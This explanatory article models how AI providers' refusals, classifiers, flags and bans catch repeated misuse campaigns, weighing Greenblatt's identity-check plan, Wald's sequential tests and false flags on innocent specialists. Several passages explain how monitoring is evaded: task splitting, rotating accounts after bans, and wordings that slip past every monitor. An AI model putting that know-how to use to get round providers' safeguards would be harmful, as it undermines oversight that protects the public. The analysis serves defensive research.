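# Detection risk in repeated attempts to misuse AI systems

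## What a failed misuse attempt leaves on record

Most people use large AI models through a provider, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) or Google (Gemini), that runs the models on computers it controls. Every request passes through those computers, whether it comes from a website, an app or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Providers forbid uses such as weapons development, fraud and breaking into computer networks. They train their models to decline such requests, and they also monitor the requests they receive.

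Someone trying to culture a dangerous pathogen or break into a bank's network would need a model's help at many steps and would probably run into its safeguards at several of them. A misuse campaign is all the attempts that one person or group makes towards one harmful goal, across every session and account they use. Some of these attempts may be jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block, but many attempts will fail.

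The central question about repeated misuse attempts is whether failures have consequences for the attacker. If they have none, an attacker who keeps rewording the request will nearly always succeed eventually, and a good safeguard only delays this. If each failure leaves a trace that the provider can connect with earlier ones, persistence may expose the attacker.

OpenAI's defence relies partly on attempts at misuse leaving traces and meeting obstacles. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model released that September, says that a single answer slipping past one layer of protection against biological weapons is less worrying because an attacker would likely need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps. OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and bans to hinder this troubleshooting. It presents this reasoning as a hypothesis, which seems appropriate.

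### From the request to the flag

When a user asks for prohibited help with a virus, the provider has the whole text of the exchange. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists prompts, the model's replies and uploaded files as material that its automated tools examine. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, cover everything the model reads, including search results, connected files and its stored memory of the user.

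The model itself may refuse the request. A refusal is a visible decision by the model or the service not to help, and on its own it leaves little behind. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, says the models are stateless, meaning they store no prompts. Unless another system supplies the history, a model that refused a user a minute ago has no access to that exchange when the same user starts a new conversation. Any lasting record of the failure must be kept by the software around the model.

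That software starts with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a particular harm. For Astra, OpenAI runs two tiers of them on all conversations. A fast classifier flags content about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity and sends it to a slower reasoning model, which places the reply in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes, and can pause the reply partway through while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful.

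The user sees only a delay, a missing answer or, on Fable 5, a notice that a less capable Claude model has taken over. Anthropic also bills for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, which it says is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to requests blocked for biology, work on frontier language models, or distillation (copying a model by training another on its output). Anthropic chose these categories because its classifiers produce the fewest false positives there. The amount is probably trivial for a serious attacker, but Anthropic charges it from the first blocked request, before anyone has looked at the account.

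A block is weak evidence about the intent of the person who made the request. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says the same about blocked outputs. Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5, so its classifiers stop some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, and a virologist doing legitimate work can be blocked too.

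Providers therefore need a way to record that a request looks like misuse without accusing the user. This internal record is called a flag, and the provider may or may not disclose it to the user.

### From the flag to the ban

Microsoft gives the clearest public description of how flags add up. Its abuse monitoring scores each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts count as a sign of intent and raise the score, so a blocked attempt that would mean little alone counts against a customer who keeps trying. This description dates from mid-2025, but the system is still in place. In October 2025, Microsoft extended its data terms to more models, and those terms describe the same search for recurring content and behaviour.

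A high score leads to review. At Microsoft, another AI model normally checks a sample of the customer's prompts and replies first, and an employee may step in if the automated verdict is too uncertain. Google's *Abuse monitoring* rules for the Gemini API provide for manual review of a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's reviewers assess a flagged item together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, and can dismiss it as low risk. Earlier failures matter here because a reviewer who can see them can tell a user who asked once and moved on from one who made the same request in six different wordings.

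Some consequences can take effect before anyone decides whether to close the account. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove them after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, for accounts OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the company switches Astra to a stricter refusal boundary and gives its monitors more context. In cybersecurity, the stricter boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that other users can get, which is help with work that serves both defenders and attackers. Under rules like these, failing can make the next attempt harder, so we can't assume that every attempt in a campaign has the same chance of success.

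The provider may then contact the user directly. OpenAI's help page on account restrictions describes a warning as notice that account activity may conflict with OpenAI's rules, and lists attempts to bypass safeguards as one possible reason. A suspension temporarily limits access. A ban permanently closes the account and may follow if violations continue after a warning.

OpenAI sorts requests that businesses send to GPT-5 through its API by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops its access to the model. The company introduced these checks with GPT-5 and currently enforces them against suspicious biology and chemistry requests. It still published the policy in November 2026, though the wording names no later model. The delay makes sense for a software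 company that has to find the one customer responsible, though it seems generous if the organisation is itself the attacker. In high-confidence cases, OpenAI blocks the individual end user without waiting, and it says it currently has no way to reverse such a block.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate procedure for hacking. When suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI can block one end user or the whole organisation from the models concerned. The restriction lasts seven days, but a customer who thinks it is mistaken can ask support to lift it sooner.

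The other companies' rules are similar but less specific. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds, and lists repeated violations as a ground for a ban. Microsoft emails the customer after confirming abuse and usually lets them explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Google can write to the customer, limit use, suspend access or, as a last resort, close the account. Closure can extend to other Google services, which would hurt someone who keeps their email and files there far more than losing an API key. All four companies let users contest at least some of these decisions.

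Outsiders cannot tell how many failures trigger a warning or a ban, because none of these rules gives a number. OpenAI says that its thresholds differ between products and will keep changing, and it withholds some details of its safeguards because attackers could use them. Most of the rules also use the word "may", so they show what a company can do but not what it does in practice. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that it bans for egregious behaviour only in very limited circumstances. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, though that total includes bans for breaches such as signing up from an unsupported country.

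Detection is the event that matters for a campaign. It happens when the provider acts on the flags with a ban, a report or an investigation. A warning doesn't count as detection, because the attacker can carry on and now knows that someone has noticed. In the most serious cases, OpenAI also notifies the police, when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

### One request, one conversation, one account, many accounts

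How far a failure counts against the attacker depends on where the provider keeps the evidence.

A single request shows what someone asked for but almost nothing about who they are or why they want it. That is enough to stop a blunt demand for a weapon, but not task splitting, in which an attacker divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Checks on single requests are still useful because they don't require a history of earlier ones. According to its cybersecurity rules, OpenAI adds request-by-request blocking for customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering.

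A whole conversation can reveal a user's purpose even when no single message does. OpenAI tests Astra on difficult exchanges about violence and self-harm where this is typically the case. A conversation also shows whether someone who is refused drops the subject, explains a legitimate purpose or starts disguising the request. But if the evidence stays within that conversation, the user can leave it behind by starting a new one.

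An account's record spans days and weeks, so a stateful monitor, one that judges a request together with earlier requests, becomes useful against a patient attacker. OpenAI may act against an account over dual-use work if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, and its examples include repeated attempts to chain software exploits together. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of automated influence operations, which may look like a violation only in aggregate, since ten thousand political posts from the same customer stand out even if each post is unremarkable.

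Account records don't always distinguish one person from another. An app built on an API may send thousands of people's requests through one account, so the provider sees them mixed together. To separate them, OpenAI recommends, but does not require, a safety identifier, which is a stable code that the app's developer attaches to each end user's requests. Developers have to pass the code again for each API and session, and OpenAI also asks them to keep blocked users from opening new accounts. When misuse comes through another company's app, the record therefore depends on how well that company tracks its users. A developer who omits the identifier risks losing access for all its customers because of one customer's misuse.

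A provider can detect a misuse campaign by combining evidence from many accounts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes an attacker who spreads a harmful task over several accounts, sessions and products, with each step acceptable on its own, so a provider that looks at one account at a time may find nothing wrong. Anthropic forbids coordinating malicious activity across accounts and returning after a ban through a different account. To find violators, it compares unusual spikes in activity with typical use, checks its own data against outside reports of threats and watches forums where hackers talk. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

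All of this depends on account linkage, the provider's ability to tell that several accounts belong to one person or group. A provider can enforce a ban on returning only against people it can recognise. Detection ends the campaign if the provider can recognise the attacker, for instance through a reliable identity check, or if the police make an arrest. Otherwise, the attacker loses the account but keeps every answer already obtained, and can sign up again with a clean record.

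## The chance of finishing before being caught

An attacker is much more likely to finish a campaign if a ban only removes one account than if it ends the campaign. To calculate the difference, suppose a campaign has n steps, each needing one successful answer from the AI model. Each attempt at a step can succeed (probability a), trigger detection (probability d) or fail without being detected, in which case the attacker tries again. Assume at first that a and d stay constant and that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next.

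In this example, a = 5%, so one attempt in twenty works, and n = 10. Both are round numbers for illustration, since measured success rates vary widely between models and attack methods.

### Free retries

If d is zero, the attacker fails only by giving up. The chance that N attempts at a step all fail is (1 − a)^N, which is 36% after 20 attempts and 0.6% after 100. This chance approaches zero as N grows, so an attacker who keeps trying eventually passes every step. A step takes 1/a attempts on average, here 20, and the whole campaign takes about 200. A safeguard that cut a to 0.5% would raise the campaign's average to about 2,000 attempts, which would be a lot for a person to type but easy for a program to send.

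Some requests are harder to get answered than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by drawing each request's chance of success from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. This variation slows the attacker down. Suppose the average chance is still 5%, but many requests fall far below it and a few far above (a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 9.5). After 100 attempts at each request, about 29% would remain unanswered, compared with 0.6% if all were equally hard. An attacker who kept trying would still succeed eventually, but would spend most of the attempts on the hard requests.

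An attack success rate leaves out how much effort the attack took. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) therefore applies survival analysis, the statistics of how long something takes to happen, to repeated misuse attempts. It gives a simulated attacker a limited number of strategies and turns per strategy, then measures the chance of success within that budget. On a monitored service, detection can end the attempts at any point before the budget runs out.

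### When detection ends the campaign

Now suppose the first detection is final. Write h for the chance of a harmless failure, which is 1 − a − d. The attacker passes the step on the first attempt with probability a, on the second with probability ha, on the third with probability h²a, and so on. These add up to

a + ha + h²a + … = a / (1 − h) = a / (a + d).

Harmless failures drop out of the result because they only cause delay. All that matters is whether a success or a detection comes first. With a = 5% and d = 1%, the attacker passes a step with probability 5/6, or 83%. To finish the campaign, the attacker has to do this n times in a row, so the chance is

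(a / (a + d))^n = (5/6)^10 ≈ 16%.

If d falls to 0.1%, the chance of passing each step rises to 98% and the chance of finishing to 82%. A provider that acts on one attempt in a hundred would therefore stop most of these campaigns, while one that acts on one in a thousand would stop fewer than a fifth. Weak detection is useful because the task is long. If the attacker needed only a single answer, d = 1% would stop one campaign in six.

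The calculation also works when some steps are harder than others, since the attacker's overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. If nine steps have a = 5% and the tenth has a = 0.5%, the attacker passes that last step only a third of the time, and the chance of finishing drops from 16% to about 6%. Strong protection at a single step can therefore greatly reduce the chance of finishing, provided the attacker can't go around that step.

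Halving a has the same effect as doubling d, because the formula depends only on their ratio. Either change cuts the chance of finishing from 16% to 3.5%. So a model that refuses more reliably both delays a persistent attacker and makes them more likely to be caught before finishing, because every extra attempt is another chance of detection.

The three outcomes don't cover a successful answer that also alerts the provider. Including this case would make little difference here. If each success carried its own 1% risk of detection, the chance of finishing would be 15%.

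### When detection costs only an account

An attacker who can return under a new identity and keep the earlier answers will eventually finish, as with free retries. Each step takes 1/a attempts on average, and each attempt has probability d of losing an account, so the expected number of lost accounts is

n · d / a = 10 × 1% / 5% = 2.

Detection now makes the campaign harder and more expensive instead of ending it. If c is the money and effort needed to replace an account, detection adds about 2c to the campaign's total. Someone attempting a profitable fraud would probably accept that, unless accounts were very expensive.

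Attackers lose fewer accounts if they keep their progress after each ban. If each ban sent the attacker back to the first step, the expected number of lost accounts would be (6/5)^10 − 1, or about 5.2. An attacker might have to start over when an AI agent's work exists only on the provider's computers, but someone collecting written advice can save it.

Doubling d to 2% cuts the chance of finishing by more than three quarters if the first detection is final, but raises the expected loss from two accounts to four if the attacker can replace banned accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which tests monitoring of individual users across sessions, assumes that the provider can link an attacker's activity to a stable identifier, such as an account. It acknowledges that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, and suggests stronger identity or payment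 checks to make disposable accounts harder to get. These checks raise c and, if they work well enough, can make a ban final.

Many cases will fall in between, with a provider failing to recognise a returning attacker once or twice and then connecting the accounts. If the third detection ends the campaign, the attacker finishes by completing all ten steps with no more than two detections. The chance of finishing with no detections is still 16%. The chance with exactly one is 27%, because the detection can happen during any of the ten steps, and the chance with exactly two is 25%. The total chance of finishing is about 68%, compared with 16% when the first detection ends the campaign.

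| Chance of detection per attempt (d) | Finishes if the first detection is final | Finishes if the third detection is final | Expected accounts lost if no detection is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | over 99% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 16% | 68% | 2 |
| 2% | 3.5% | 29% | 4 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 2% | 10 |

*All rows assume ten steps and a 5% chance of success per attempt.*

Providers may also wait for several flags before banning an account. If each attempt raises a flag with probability f, the campaign collects n · f / a flags on average. Dividing by k, the number of flags that triggers a ban, gives a rough count of the accounts used up. With f = 10% and k = 5, ten steps produce an average of 20 flags and use up about four accounts. The exact average is slightly lower, about 3.6, because the last account usually has some flags but too few for a ban.

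Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argued in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that flagged queries to an image classifier hurt an attacker far more than other queries, because they can lead to throttling or suspension. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, applied this idea by counting the accounts an attack would use up. Their example is the social network X, which they say suspends users after about five to ten violations. If the limit is ten, 100 flagged posts use up ten accounts. But an attack that keeps its flags that low might need a million unflagged posts. X allows 2,400 posts a day, so these would use up about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one each time they reached the limit. An ordinary cap on use can therefore force an attacker to open more accounts than the bans do.

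### Attackers who differ

So far every attacker has faced the same d. Suppose instead that the provider never detects half of them, perhaps because they disguise their requests well, and that the other half face d = 2%. The average is still 1%. If detection is final, everyone in the first half finishes, along with 3.5% of the second half. About 52% of all campaigns then succeed, compared with 16% when every attacker faced d = 1%.

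This example is extreme, but any spread in d around the same average raises the share of attackers who finish, because those who are harder to detect gain more than those who are easier to detect lose. A provider that knows only its average detection rate will therefore tend to overestimate how many campaigns it stops.

The mix of remaining attackers also changes as a campaign goes on. Both types start out equally common, but only 16% of those who have passed five steps are detectable, and the average d has fallen from 1% to about 0.3%. Of those who finish, 97% are people the provider could never have detected. No individual's risk has changed, but someone watching the totals might conclude that attackers were learning or that the monitor was getting worse.

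Demographers know this effect well. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives released prisoners as one example. Their rate of reoffending falls with time since release, and it can fall even if no individual becomes less likely to reoffend. If one group has a constant high risk and another a constant low risk, members of the high-risk group reoffend sooner and drop out of the count, leaving a larger share of low-risk people.

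Criminologists face the same problem when they estimate how much crime each offender commits. Blumstein and Cohen call it a strong assumption that all offenders have the same chance of arrest for a crime, because a core of professionals may offend often and rarely get caught. *Who Gets Caught Doing Crime* found some evidence of such offenders among prison inmates. A small group of high-rate offenders had got away with crimes for many years and had short or nonexistent records. But the police had eventually caught all of them, so the study couldn't show how many similar people were still free.

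Lammers et al. (2012) used the Dutch DNA database to compare offenders the police had identified with those they had not. The database links crimes to the same person even when the police don't know who that person is. An AI provider has no equally good record of the users it fails to notice. If it studies only the users it banned, it will learn mostly about less skilled misusers.

### Detection after the last request

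The formulas only cover the period up to the attacker's last successful request, but the harm usually comes later. Banning the attacker after that request achieves little, since they already have all the answers they needed. A report to the police could still stop the attack if the remaining work takes long enough.

Biological work is slow. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, to complete tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the other half had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The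 experiment left out acquiring materials and setting up the laboratory, so a real attempt by similar novices would probably take longer. An expert would need less time, and newer models may give better help.

If an investigation has a 20% chance of reaching the attacker in each month after the last request, an attacker who then needs four months of laboratory work would have a 41% chance of finishing undisturbed. That would cut the overall chance of success from 16% to under 7%. For a cyberattack launched two days after the last request, the delay would reduce the chance of success only slightly. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, describes AI agents that carry out attacks at machine speed and on a global scale, which leaves investigators little time.

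Slow enforcement can also hurt the defender while requests are still coming in. If a ban takes effect three steps after the attempt that triggered it, only detection in the first seven of ten steps can stop the attacker, and the chance of finishing rises from 16% to 28%. Detection helps only if enforcement follows quickly enough. A comment on *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* illustrates this with an absurd example: if someone could destroy the universe by snapping their fingers, no amount of surveillance would help.

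### Greenblatt's case for bans and identity checks

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a plan for this problem in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024), which he wrote for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Attackers could jailbreak every leading model at the time, but he argued that a provider could still prevent catastrophic misuse if the attacker needed many queries and being caught once would end the attempt.

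For biology, the plan starts by removing dangerous material from the main model's training data. Users with a reason to ask about biology can use a separate model, but only after an identity check, such as submitting a passport. The check makes it hard to hold several accounts and helps the police identify a suspect. A varied set of AI monitors then scores the queries and answers, and human experts audit the most suspicious ones. If they find signs of bioterrorism, the provider permanently bans the user and contacts the FBI. The provider also permanently bans users who attempt a jailbreak. Today's large providers are much less strict and often begin with a warning.

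Greenblatt gives the example of an attacker who needs 100 queries, each with a 5% chance of detection. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the provider catches the attacker 99.4% of the time. This is the earlier formula with a = 95%, d = 5% and n = 100. A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 dangerous queries would be enough to catch this attacker almost every time, if human auditors can deal with the innocent queries it also flags.

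The weakest assumption is probably that the risk of detection is independent for each query. If an attacker finds a wording that the monitors miss, the monitors may miss it every time. Suppose half of the attackers have such a wording and the other half face a 10% risk per query. The average risk is still 5%, but half of the campaigns now succeed. Greenblatt's defence is to use different kinds of monitors, so that one wording would have to get past all of them. Some check only the question, some only the answer, and some a random paraphrase.

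A critic replied that attacks on automated detectors often succeed at least half the time. Greenblatt answered that the attackers in those tests could probably keep trying until something worked, whereas his plan would ban them early. That seems fair as long as attackers can't practise elsewhere. He also proposed a test of the whole system, in which experts in biology and AI try to make about 50 varied bioterrorism queries. The system passes if they are very likely to get caught, even though they know its general design and can prepare on other models.

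The 99.4% figure applies to one attacker. If 200 people tried, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one finished. Greenblatt raises this problem and proposes requiring the provider to either shut down the service or make detection substantially more reliable once the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the model. If the attackers came one after another, the chance that anyone finished before the provider caught the fourth would be about 2%. The rule would work less well if many attackers started at once, and it could require a company to close a product because its safeguards are catching people.

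A high chance of detection also depends on n being large. Greenblatt assumes that serious help with a biological weapon would take at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands. The laboratory trial gives some support for this, at least for novices. Its AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or nearly 900 over 39 sessions. A monitor that caught one in 300 suspicious prompts would catch 95% of people who sent 900 of them. But much of what a novice asks about is ordinary laboratory technique. If only 90 of the 900 prompts were suspicious, the monitor would catch 26% of these people.

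One reader of the post objected that attackers would need fewer queries with more capable models. If a model knew more than human experts, a handful of answers might be enough to do serious harm. At a 5% chance of detection per query, an attacker who needed 30 queries would finish before being caught 21% of the time, and one who needed ten would do so 60% of the time. A model this capable would also attract stronger attackers, including states, which have little reason to misuse a model that only matches the experts they can hire. The provider would have to stop these attackers while being able to tolerate fewer failures.

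Greenblatt agreed that this seemed right but thought it might not happen until AI had already transformed the world. The exception he could imagine was a specialised system for designing drugs or viruses, where a human might have to screen every request. It now looks as though this could happen sooner. By August 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that leading models outperformed almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialties. The laboratory trial suggests that good answers don't quickly make a novice competent, but an experienced virologist may need far fewer of them.

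The plan accepts many more failures for cybercrime. Greenblatt reasons that thousands of people already hack for a living, so AI adds to the danger mainly by making their work cheaper. Keeping the damage below $100 million might only require limiting criminal queries to 100,000, whereas a few hundred could be too many in biology. The provider probably can't demand a passport from every user of its main model, so a banned user would often lose only an account. He suggests estimating the total damage and introducing identity checks if it gets too high. This approach depends on AI not being far better than human hackers, and on the damage building up slowly enough to measure.

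AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies, is also fairly optimistic about misuse through providers' services. It argues that companies largely know how to prevent such misuse, that everyone would notice serious misuse before it became catastrophic, and that companies could then stop offering their models widely. That is plausible for fraud and hacking, where small crimes usually come before large ones. In biology, the early warning would have to come from failed attempts that the provider detected, because the first successful attempt could be catastrophic.

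## How weak signals add up, and who is wrongly flagged

How soon a provider detects a misuse campaign depends partly on how much evidence it requires before acting. Banning people at the first flag stops attackers early but also bans many innocent users, while waiting until the provider is nearly certain may let the attacker finish first. Statisticians handle this kind of decision by weighing each new piece of evidence and adding it to a running total.

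### Weighing one flag

The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if the user is an attacker divided by its probability if the user is innocent. If a monitor flags 20% of an attacker's requests and 1% of an innocent user's, a flag has a ratio of 20. An unflagged request has a ratio of 0.81 (80% divided by 99%), which is slight evidence of innocence.

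If the events are independent, the ratios multiply, so two flags together have a ratio of 400. An event equally common among attackers and innocent users has a ratio of 1, and a provider learns nothing from it even if it happens a hundred times. Task splitting is hard to catch because each harmless-looking request has a ratio close to 1.

### Wald's two lines

The statistician Abraham Wald turned this idea into a procedure in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The observer multiplies the running total by the ratio of each new event. If the total rises above an upper threshold, the observer decides that the user is an attacker, and if it falls below a lower threshold, that the user is innocent. In between, the observer waits for more evidence. In practice, people usually add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios themselves.

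The lines depend on how many mistakes the observer will accept. To catch 99% of attackers while wrongly accusing about 1% of innocent users, the upper line should be 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the lower line 0.01/0.99 = 1/99. The upper line limits wrongful accusations because an attacker is at least 99 times as likely as an innocent user to produce any series of events that reaches it. An attacker's chance of reaching it can't exceed 100%, so an innocent user's chance can't exceed 1/99, or about 1%.

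Suppose the monitor flags only the second and fifth of a user's first five requests. The total starts at 1, falls to 0.81 after the first request, rises to 16 after the second, falls to 13 and then 11, and reaches 211 after the fifth. This is above the upper line, so the provider acts. If a user sends 22 unflagged requests in a row, the total falls below the lower line.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. Needing fewer observations matters in detecting misuse because each extra request the provider waits for could complete another step of the campaign.

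The lower line is less useful to an AI provider, because an attacker may start a campaign after months of ordinary use. A variant called the cumulative sum never lets the total of the logarithms fall below zero, so a long harmless history cannot offset later suspicious requests. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to AI conversations, adding up weak risk scores turn by turn until they cross an alarm line. However, because the monitor never clears anyone, an innocent person who uses the service for long enough will eventually cross the line by chance.

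### How four failures gave away a network scanner

Computer security has a close precedent. Hackers often look for a way into a network by port scanning, which means trying to connect to many of its addresses. Jung, Paxson and colleagues used Wald's test to spot these hackers from their failed connections in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004).

"Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing" assumes that a legitimate visitor's attempt to reach a new address succeeds 80% of the time and a scanner's only 20%. A failure is therefore four times as likely for a scanner as for a legitimate visitor, so each failure multiplies the running ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4. If the detector flags a visitor when the ratio reaches 99, three failures in a row are not enough (4³ = 64) but four are (4⁴ = 256).

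Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories. At the larger one, in Berkeley, the method identified every scanner that the laboratory's existing system had found. It needed four attempts on average and never more than six. The existing system needed about 21, because it waited until a visitor had tried 20 addresses.

Failed connections helped distinguish scanners from legitimate users because the two groups choose addresses differently. A legitimate user normally looks up a server by name and gets an address that works. A scanner has to guess, and only about 4% of the Berkeley laboratory's addresses were in use. Detection takes more attempts when the two groups' success rates are closer. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time instead of 20%, the expected number of attempts needed to detect them would rise from 5.4 to 11.8.

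The accuracy figures should be treated with some caution. Nobody had a complete list of the real scanners, so Jung and colleagues labelled many visitors as suspects because most of their connections had failed, which is also what the method measures. They admit their argument is "nearly circular". The comparison with the existing system is more convincing because that system identified its scanners by a different rule.

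### Why a refusal is weaker evidence

A refused AI request reflects a judgement about its content, whereas a connection fails because no machine answers at that address. That judgement can be very broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with a safety margin that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helps students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model.

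A block is therefore very weak evidence that a virologist is an attacker. If the classifier blocked 90% of an attacker's biology requests and 80% of a virologist's, each block would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. It would take 40 blocks in a row to reach a threshold of 99, and a single request that got through would halve the combined ratio.

These ratios also change over time. Alsaleh and van Oorschot point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that machines and services on many networks now come and go, so even a legitimate visitor may find that a server has disappeared. AI safeguards change too. After Anthropic's update, blocks on ordinary health questions became much rarer, so a provider still using the old ratios would misjudge what a new block meant.

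It is also hard to tell which activity comes from the same person. Jung and colleagues treated each internet address as one visitor and left out scans spread over several addresses. AI providers have the same problem with attackers who use several accounts, and the opposite problem with shared business accounts, where several people's activity appears under one account.

The biggest difference between the Berkeley test and AI use is probably how common attackers are. About five in six visitors in the test were hostile or suspected of being so, which made it easy for the method's flags to be correct. The method wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 presumably innocent visitors, or 1.2%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 12 million innocent people among a billion AI users.

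### A million innocent people

Suppose an AI provider has a billion users and one in a million is malicious, which makes 1,000 attackers. Even if a monitor caught every attacker and had a false positive rate of only 0.1%, it would also flag about a million innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand would be an attacker.

People tend to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the thing it looks for is. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

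Axelsson then considers a small computer network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the alarm system catches both but also reacts to 0.1% of innocent events, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. To raise that share to 66%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. Missing some intrusions lowers the share much less. At that false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the system caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson also worries that frequent false alarms can make the true ones useless, because research on power stations and factories suggests that operators lose faith in an alarm well before most of its warnings are false.

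One answer is to wait for more than one signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such policies, because responding to every alarm costs too much and ignoring them all makes the system pointless. In the example with a billion users, requiring two independent flags reduces the number of innocent people flagged from a million to about 1,000, since 0.1% of 0.1% is one in a million. About half of the people flagged twice would then be attackers. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. The odds that a user is an attacker start at one to a million, each flag multiplies them by 1,000, and after two flags they are even.

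Requiring a second flag means the monitor misses more attackers. If it caught only 70% of them each time, it would flag 49% twice and miss the rest, unless they kept sending requests.

It also matters whether the 0.1% false-flag rate applies to each user or each request. If it applies to each request, an innocent person who sends 1,000 requests has about a 26% chance of collecting at least two false flags. Simply counting flags is therefore unfair to heavy users. Likelihood ratios are fairer because each unflagged request counts slightly in the user's favour.

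### When the flags have the same cause

The fall from a million innocent people to 1,000 depends on false flags being independent, but many are not. A biology student asks about viruses all term, a security researcher analyses malicious software every day, and a novelist may spend months working out how a character poisons someone. If their topic triggered the first flag, it will probably trigger the next one too.

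Suppose half of the million false flags are random and the other half fall on people whose work sets off the monitor almost every time. Requiring a second flag clears nearly all of the random half, leaving about 250 people. It clears almost nobody in the other half, so about 500,000 innocent people remain, and requiring a third or even a tenth flag wouldn't help them either. The provider would be flagging 500 innocent people for every attacker while believing that it was flagging only one innocent person per attacker.

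Researchers can make the same mistake when they test monitors. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, warns against counting repeated runs of the same task as independent evidence.

Jung and colleagues' method for detecting network scanners wrongly flagged 33 innocent visitors in Berkeley. Of these, 29 were web crawlers, which visit pages automatically for search engines, or proxies, which pass on traffic for many people. Their normal work produces many failed connections. Jung and colleagues suggest setting a higher threshold for such visitors or lifting their blocks automatically after a while. Either would be sensible for a biologist whose flags all concern biology, if the AI provider can tell who is a biologist.

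### Persistence and profession

What a user does after a refusal can be stronger evidence than the refusal itself. If, for illustration, 40% of attackers and 5% of innocent specialists reworded the request or invented a new purpose, that behaviour would be eight times as common among attackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company removes, or "offboards", users who consistently try to jailbreak its model.

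Rewording a question does not prove misuse, because a researcher will naturally try to clarify a harmless question that the model has misunderstood. Someone who does this once will probably do it again, so ten rewordings of one question are much weaker evidence of misuse than ten independent events would be.

Another approach is to compare each user with others who do similar work. Hospitals do something like this when they monitor surgeons, because a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more deaths. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* describes a cumulative sum that scores each outcome against that patient's expected risk of death. When the sum is set to detect a doubling in the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 1% risk has a likelihood ratio of nearly 2, compared with 1.33 for a patient with a 50% risk. If the high-risk patient survives,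 the ratio is 0.67, so a surgeon whose results are normal for such patients doesn't build up a bad score.

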